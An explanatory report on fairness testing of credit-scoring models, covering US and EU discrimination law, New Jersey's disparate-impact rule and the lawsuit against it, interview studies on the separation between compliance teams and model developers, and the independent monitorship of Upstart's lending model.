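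Like Dai and colleagues, Lipton and colleagues find that separate cut-offs are the most efficient correction in theory. They prove that separate cut-offs are at least as accurate as any blind model with the same approval rate in each group, because they choose the best prospects within each group. On the admissions data, separate cut-offs gave an adverse impact ratio of 0.783, against 0.776 for the blind method at the same accuracy. The blind method could not raise the ratio any further, but separate cut-offs could bring it to about 1 with a further loss of less than 1 per cent in accuracy.

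If the permitted inputs reveal everyone's group, a blind model can reproduce any rule that uses the group openly. Lipton and colleagues consider the blind version "no less legally suspect", and a judge who agreed could forbid both or allow both. They prefer open use where society accepts helping disadvantaged groups, because policymakers can see a cut-off and argue about it. Before a lender that may not use the group openly releases a corrected model, its compliance team should look at the members of group B whom the old model approved and the new one refuses. If they are more likely to repay than the people replacing them, the new model is probably using a trait that, like hair length, is linked to group but irrelevant to repayment.

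### Using the applicant's group in each decision

Separate cut-offs let a lender approve the strongest applicants in each group first, and the lender can set them so that nobody in the worse-treated group loses a loan. In American law, however, they are the clearest example of disparate treatment, because an applicant's race can change the result. ECOA forbids disparate treatment in credit. In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

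Credit law used to make an important exception for special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to a disadvantaged group under a written plan. According to Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendment, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility for these programmes. The CFPB cited the Harvard case in support of this restriction. The lawsuit that Rouzer describes challenges three changes to Regulation B, apparently including this one.

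Race-based eligibility was already risky for private organisations. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, from running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court found that the contest probably violated an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts, which include loans.

### New Jersey's rule

New Jersey may require a lender to choose a model because it is less discriminatory, which critics of model selection say lenders must not do. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on December 15, 2025, under the state's Law Against Discrimination. Under the rules, a neutral practice that burdens a protected group is illegal unless the practice is necessary for a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" and no less discriminatory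 alternative would achieve the same interest. The division has confirmed that this applies to automated decisions in every area the law covers, including credit.

The first draft of the rule required an alternative to be "equally effective". The division removed those words after the state bar association and the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey objected. An alternative must still serve the lender's interest, but it may cost somewhat more or be somewhat less efficient. The change could matter to the invented lender, whose candidate 4 closes the statistical parity gap but is less accurate and less profitable than the current model. Under the draft, the lender could have answered that candidate 4 was not equally effective. Now it would have to argue that the loss of accuracy and profit is too great, and the division leaves that to be decided case by case.

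In housing and housing finance, the lender must prove that no such alternative exists, but in employment, public services and contracting, the person complaining must prove that one does. The rule does not clearly assign this burden for credit cards and personal loans.

Proving that no better model exists may be impossible. Gillis and colleagues could do it for some linear models on a fixed dataset, but nobody has a practical method for every kind of model a lender might use. Bankers asked the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights to require only a search for alternatives. The Division refused, though a lender may present the results of a search as part of its proof. A record of which candidate models the compliance team tested, and why it rejected each one, is therefore valuable evidence. But a plaintiff from group A would also see from that record that the lender compared models by race.

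The bankers also asked for protection for lenders that comply with federal fair-lending law, but the division answered that it had no power to grant this. So a card company that satisfies the amended Regulation B can still break New Jersey's rule. A lender that buys a model from a software company must still take reasonable steps to check the model, and may be liable even if it takes those steps.

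### The mortgage bankers' lawsuit

The Mortgage Bankers Association, a national trade group, sued New Jersey's attorney general and the division's director in federal court on September 3, 2026. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association claims that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides the rule. The association wants the court to strike down the whole rule, or at least the parts on housing and home lending.

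The association argues that New Jersey abandoned the limits that the Supreme Court placed on disparate-impact claims in *Inclusive Communities*. A complainant can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large or statistically significant. The lender then has to prove that no alternative exists. The association says lenders will therefore find it safest to make race-conscious choices, which ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Lawsuit challenges New Jersey's disparate impact rule*, a page by the association's lawyers, says there is "only one reliable way" to avoid liability, which is to sort customers by race.

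The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights had dealt with most of these points before the suit, when business groups raised them in comments on the draft. It replied that a gap alone is not enough, because a complainant must identify the practice that causes it. It refused to set a minimum size for the gap because people might take any figure as permission to discriminate below it. It put the burden of proof on housing providers and lenders because they have information about their own practices, and it cited a 2004 New Jersey appeals court decision that had done the same.

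The division also rejected the claim that its rule leaves businesses a "Hobson's Choice" between liability for disparate impact and deliberate discrimination. It argued that the Harvard case was about university admissions and does not limit state discrimination law. This reply is weaker because it rests partly on a dissenting opinion, which has no legal force, and on a 1987 Supreme Court decision on affirmative action at work that today's Court might not follow. The association also objected to a clause under which an interest in diversity can justify a practice that has a disparate impact. The division answered that the clause is no defence to a claim of disparate treatment.

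If a lender may lawfully compare neutral models by their results for each group and adopt the one with the smaller gap, it can comply with New Jersey's rule without treating any applicant differently by race. If that comparison is itself disparate treatment, the association is right that state law requires what federal law forbids. The Supreme Court's wording in *Inclusive Communities* favours the state. The Court described a valid alternative as one that has "less disparate impact" and serves the organisation's legitimate needs, and identifying such an alternative requires comparing results by group. But the Court also warned in that case against pushing organisations towards racial quotas. Justice Scalia had predicted in *Ricci* that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is consistent with the equal protection clause, and this suit could lead to that decision.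 News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling.

### The law in Europe

European law separates direct from indirect discrimination, much as American law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers services such as lending. Under it, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A bank that keeps a model with a 15-point gap when an equally accurate one has a 5-point gap would struggle to show that its model is necessary, so choosing the model with the smaller gap fits the directive well.

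Open use of a protected attribute is harder to defend, even if it makes predictions more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down a rule that had let insurers use statistics to justify charging men and women different premiums. EU law allows "positive action" to prevent or compensate for disadvantages, but the directive leaves this choice to member states, so a bank would need support in its national law. In employment cases, the court has rejected automatic preference for equally qualified women but accepted a preference that leaves room for each candidate's circumstances. A fixed lower cut-off for one ethnic group looks like an automatic preference. Article 4a of the AI Act lets a bank process ethnic data to correct bias, but it does not create an exception to these rules.

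Using a proxy variable may not protect a European bank from a discrimination claim either. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and at ordinary height elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to ethnic origin, even though it affected every resident. It also held that a neighbour who was not Roma could complain. By the same reasoning, a bank that lowered its cut-off for one district because of its residents' ethnic origin could face a claim of direct discrimination from applicants elsewhere.

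## How well does the separation work inside companies?

Lenders have tested their credit models for discrimination for decades, but regulators keep their examinations confidential and lenders seldom publish their procedures. The best evidence on how the two teams work together is therefore what members of both have told researchers. Black and colleagues carried out the first such study of American lenders. One company, Upstart, also let outsiders test its model and publish much of what they found.

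### Thirty-five interviews

Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people through their professional networks and referrals. Thirty-five people from dozens of organisations took part. By main role, they were 11 engineers, 10 people at vendors and other outside firms, 7 lawyers and 7 regulators. Each interview lasted up to an hour. The researchers asked engineers about methods and measures, and lawyers about how the law shaped their testing.

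A sample like this can show that a practice exists and how the people involved explain it, but not how common it is. It includes nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Participants may have left out awkward details because their work is legally sensitive, and people who declined to take part may have had more of them. The researchers cite only five participants who confirmed that developers had no access to protected attributes, three who said developers could not see test results either, and three who saw firms moving away from this arrangement.

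The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, when the lenders they describe still expected federal examiners to ask about gaps between groups.

### Changing a model without seeing the test

Every participant who worked at a lender subject to fair-lending law described a team responsible for fair lending. Many lenders first sort their models by risk. Models that approve applications or set prices get the full test for disparate impact, while models that affect customers less directly get a lighter review. But practice varied widely. A lawyer at one institution said it often skipped the statistical test for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it was not sure what it would change if a model did badly on it.

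The separation causes the most trouble when a model fails a fairness test. One engineer described a long back-and-forth in which developers tried to fix a model without access to the analysis. A lawyer said it takes a lot of time to explain a model to another team well enough for that team to test it. An outside adviser thought doing this properly would require two complete modelling teams. Another engineer wanted developers to design for fairness from the start, but for a long time the compliance team was reluctant even to talk. The engineer eventually left, partly for that reason.

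Blind correction can be slow. Suppose the invented lender's model has 30 inputs, and dropping one particular input would narrow the gap enough to pass. Developers who hear only "pass" or "fail", and drop one input at a time in random order, will need 15 or 16 attempts on average. If each review takes two weeks, that is about seven months. If they submit all 30 versions together, the compliance team can find the right one in a single review and tell them only which one passed. A lender could therefore avoid much of the delay by changing how the teams exchange models, without showing developers any group data.

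Dropping inputs one at a time and retraining was also the main correction most participants reported. A former regulator said that companies generally go no further. The method suited small, simple models, but many participants doubted that it works on large ones. The tests by Blattner and colleagues described earlier support that doubt.

Lenders keep using the older method largely because of the legal caution described earlier, and because regulators had never formally approved the newer ones. One engineer found the compliance team defensive about suggested improvements, because the lender's legal position was that it already did everything it had to. Weber and colleagues complained in 2020 that the wall largely prevents developers from using newer fairness methods. But removing the wall would not be enough, because a compliance team with the group data could already run those methods itself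 if the lender's lawyers allowed it.

### Who decides, and why lenders test at all

One engineer explained that business executives can reject a fairer model as not worth its cost, provided the business accepts the legal risk. Executives also make the final decision on how much performance an alternative model may lose, usually case by case. Some companies accept no loss at all. One participant, who called the whole question of acceptable loss "the source of half of my misery in life", had heard model builders argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

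Another participant objected that lenders apply a double standard, because they may let a model already in use deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it, but reject a fairer model for a similar loss. At the invented lender, candidate 4 closes the statistical parity gap and is 2.1 per cent less accurate than the current model (73.0 against 74.6 per cent). That loss is within the 2.5 per cent limit, but a rule allowing no loss would exclude the candidate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a lender that tolerates deterioration avoids the cost of rebuilding, and a model that starts out worse will also deteriorate. But it makes it hard to claim that a loss of this size would damage the business.

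Participants said lenders test because of legal risk. Regulators such as the CFPB can examine a lender without waiting for a complaint, and one lawyer's institution worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. The lawyer said the institution would not review models at all without the legal risk. An adviser who also knew the insurance industry had seen no regular testing there, and thought insurers would not start until they were required to.

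One engineer said lenders tested mainly for race and sex, although the law also covers other characteristics, because examiners seemed satisfied with that. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator saw a large gap between lenders that wanted to find a fairer model and those that mainly wanted to show they had tried.

If lenders tested mainly because of examinations, federal testing requirements matter more than the separation, and those requirements have weakened. Even before it changed Regulation B, the CFPB had announced that it would no longer pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. State law and private claims remain, but participants described lawsuits as the weaker motive. The interviews ended too early to show whether lenders have since cut back on testing.

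### What some lenders do instead

A few lenders have begun to separate model development from fairness testing without using separate teams. The developers finish the best-performing model they can, "draw a line", and only then test it for gaps, so the results can't influence the first version. The protection is weaker for the second version, because if the model fails, the people who fix it may be the ones who have seen the results. One adviser saw firms dealing with this by specifying who within the development team does the testing.

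Another lender uses group data only after training a model. It varies the inputs and settings, trains a model, measures the gap between groups and uses the result to guide the next attempt. Its lawyers accepted this because training never used the group data, but a plaintiff might not accept that distinction, as with any very long search. The lender with the capped bias estimator gives developers a few results while they work. One engineer's employer went further and reduced bias with generative adversarial networks, neural networks that train against each other. The engineer found this far more effective than dropping inputs, but gave no figures.

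Companies keep protected attributes from developers mainly for independence and legal caution. People who want to release a model should not also grade it, so the compliance team needs its own audit set and control of the final test. Developers could still see results from other records. Legal caution is a better reason to hide applicants' race from developers than to hide the size of the gap between groups, because a few coarse scores reveal little about any one applicant.

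Hiding test results from developers therefore seems the hardest part to defend. It causes many of the problems that participants described, including repeated reviews, duplicated work and crude corrections. Showing developers a racial gap does carry a legal risk, because changing the model in response could count as acting with race in mind. But a developer ordered to change the model after a discrimination test also knows roughly why.

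### The monitoring of Upstart

Upstart runs a lending platform whose machine-learning model uses applicants' education and credit history to assess and price personal loans for banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that using education data made loans more expensive for people who had attended colleges with mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, Upstart, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm worked with two analytics firms, including BLDS, which is now a plaintiff in the lawsuit over Regulation B.

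Before the monitoring began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to one racial minority had, on average, the same figure as other colleges.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four public reports, gives the fullest account of the tests. The monitor first looked for proxy variables and found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that did not seem to be the main reason they predicted repayment. The test could not detect proxies that form when the model combines several inputs.

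The monitor then compared approval rates and looked for alternatives whenever a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. Only the results for Black applicants met both conditions. The invented lender's ratio of 0.75 is well below the 0.90 threshold.

To find alternatives, the monitor tried many combinations of inputs and training settings. Changes for two of the resulting models are given relative to Upstart's own model, and the error is on a confidential scale where lower is better.

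| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Number of applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have raised its direct income. Its partners would have borne the expected loss and could have taken their money elsewhere.

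### How much accuracy to give up

The dispute was over whether Model 2 was as good as Upstart's own model for business purposes. Upstart estimates a model's error by dividing its past borrowers into equal parts, testing on each part after training on the others, and averaging the results. With five parts, the average had a standard error of about 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart accepts this much uncertainty whenever it releases a model, so an alternative within 10 points should count as equally good. Model 2 qualified under that rule, but Model 4 did not.

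Upstart objected that the comparison should measure how the two models differ when tested on the same borrowers. Suppose one model's errors on five parts of the data are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the other's are 5 points higher each time. The first model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the second model's average is within the monitor's range, even though the second model is worse on every part. Most of the uncertainty comes from which borrowers are in each part, and that affects both models alike.

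Upstart has the stronger statistical argument. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing a lender does. With at least 15 results instead of five, the monitor calculated a range of about 5 points, which Model 2 only just met. A lender should not be allowed to reject a fairer model just because it has measured its own model more precisely.

The monitor's stronger argument is that a measurable difference may be too small to matter. To check this, the monitor trained a standard model and a less discriminatory model on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points higher than the standard model's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five parts of the later data. This suggests that a small advantage in development can disappear in use. But this is only one test, and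 the monitor had used some of the later data to decide which inputs to remove, which may have helped the less discriminatory model.

The profit estimates are more useful for deciding what matters, and a 3.6 per cent fall is hard to dismiss. But they were calculated as if Upstart's existing model were exactly right, although the monitor had found that it overestimated defaults. They also leave out profit from applicants Upstart refused who would have repaid. When the monitor compared only how well the models identified defaulters, Model 2 did as well as the original.

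In the final report under the same title, Relman Colfax (2024) reported that Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. Upstart also developed a new method, but planned to use it to reduce gaps only when the ratio was below 0.80 because of the method's operating costs. Between 0.80 and 0.90, Upstart would generally use a more traditional search. The monitor wanted Upstart to use the new method, if it worked, whenever the ratio was below 0.90.

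The monitor warned that a lender will rarely adopt an alternative if it has to match the original exactly, and that even elaborate testing may then become "window-dressing". But it acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

At Upstart, the monitor had estimates of applicants' race, access to the model and the skills to search for a better one, so hidden data were not the obstacle. Safeguards for confidential information did make the work much slower than an internal test. The parties identified a specific alternative with a smaller gap but disagreed about its drawbacks, a question the lender would still have had to settle if its developers could see everything.

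### Companies and agencies without the data

At many technology companies nobody has data on race, so a compliance team has none to keep from developers. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Nearly all said access to data on personal characteristics was a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data generally knew people's age and gender and often tested for differences. Few participants had data on race unless they worked in hiring, healthcare or, occasionally, finance. One who worked on a social media product said that people asked "Where's race?" at every assessment.

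Companies had several reasons for not collecting data on protected attributes. Privacy staff asked whether the company needed it. Lawyers feared that finding a gap between groups without a plan to fix it would create evidence for a lawsuit. Managers worried that users who already distrusted the company would wonder why it wanted to know their race.

The four participants from finance described the usual separation between developers and the compliance team, and one thought the lender wanted testing to be "a black box", partly so that nobody could deliberately get around it. Developers of hiring models, by contrast, could often test and correct a model before release using the data on sex and race that American employers collect for government reports. Disparate treatment is illegal in both hiring and lending, so that ban alone cannot explain why lenders keep the data from their developers.

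An earlier study, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), interviewed 35 practitioners at 10 companies and surveyed 267 more. Andrus and colleagues note that most of those surveyed thought tools for checking fairness without individual data on personal characteristics would be very useful. LinkedIn's encrypted system, which Osoba and colleagues describe, is a rare example of such a tool in regular use.

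Poor communication between teams also occurs outside lending. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people at seven very large technology companies who build recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. These developers lacked time for fairness work and had no common vocabulary with the legal, data and fairness teams. The interviews date from 2022 and the sample is very small, but they suggest that lenders would still have some of their communication problems even if developers could see the test results.

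American federal agencies have the same shortage of data on a larger scale. In January 2021 President Biden ordered them to assess whether their programmes served all groups fairly; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the plans of 25 agencies and found that 21 named missing demographic data as a substantial barrier. Eight planned to change their forms, four to link records, two to run surveys and one to estimate the missing data. Thirteen described their planned changes only partly or in general terms.

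Much of the difficulty comes from laws meant to protect the public. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits agencies to collecting only the personal information they need and restricts how they share it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, an agency usually needs approval, which can take months, before it adds a question to a form. Some agencies ended up guessing people's race. As late as 2022, the Department of Agriculture recorded it by "visual observation" when it had no other information.

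Gupta and colleagues propose a separation much like the one at banks. A unit that assesses fairness would hold the demographic data, and the staff who run the programme would not see them. The Treasury's Office of Tax Analysis, for example, could receive census data that tax auditors could not. The study of tax audits described earlier divided the work in a similar way. If an agency has no demographic data, this separation could make collecting them acceptable to people who fear misuse.

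### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares how groups fare with and without the separation. Black and colleagues asked about procedures and did not collect approval rates. Relman Colfax compared one company's model with alternative models, not different ways of organising teams. Indirect evidence suggests that keeping group data out of training has a disadvantage. For example, in an experiment by Dai and colleagues, their direct method did much better than choosing among random models. But a lender that gave its developers group data might still not let them use such a method.

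Researchers could study this using mortgage records, which include applicants' race. If they knew when each lender first let developers see fairness test results, they could compare the change in its racial gap in approvals with the change at lenders that kept the results hidden. But a lender that relaxes its rules may also care more about fairness, so its gap might have narrowed anyway.

An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could give several teams the same loan records, choose at random which teams see the gaps between groups while they work, and test every finished model on new applicants. If the gaps in the finished models typically varied by about 5 points between teams working under the same rules, the experiment would need about 16 teams that see the gaps and 16 that don't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference.
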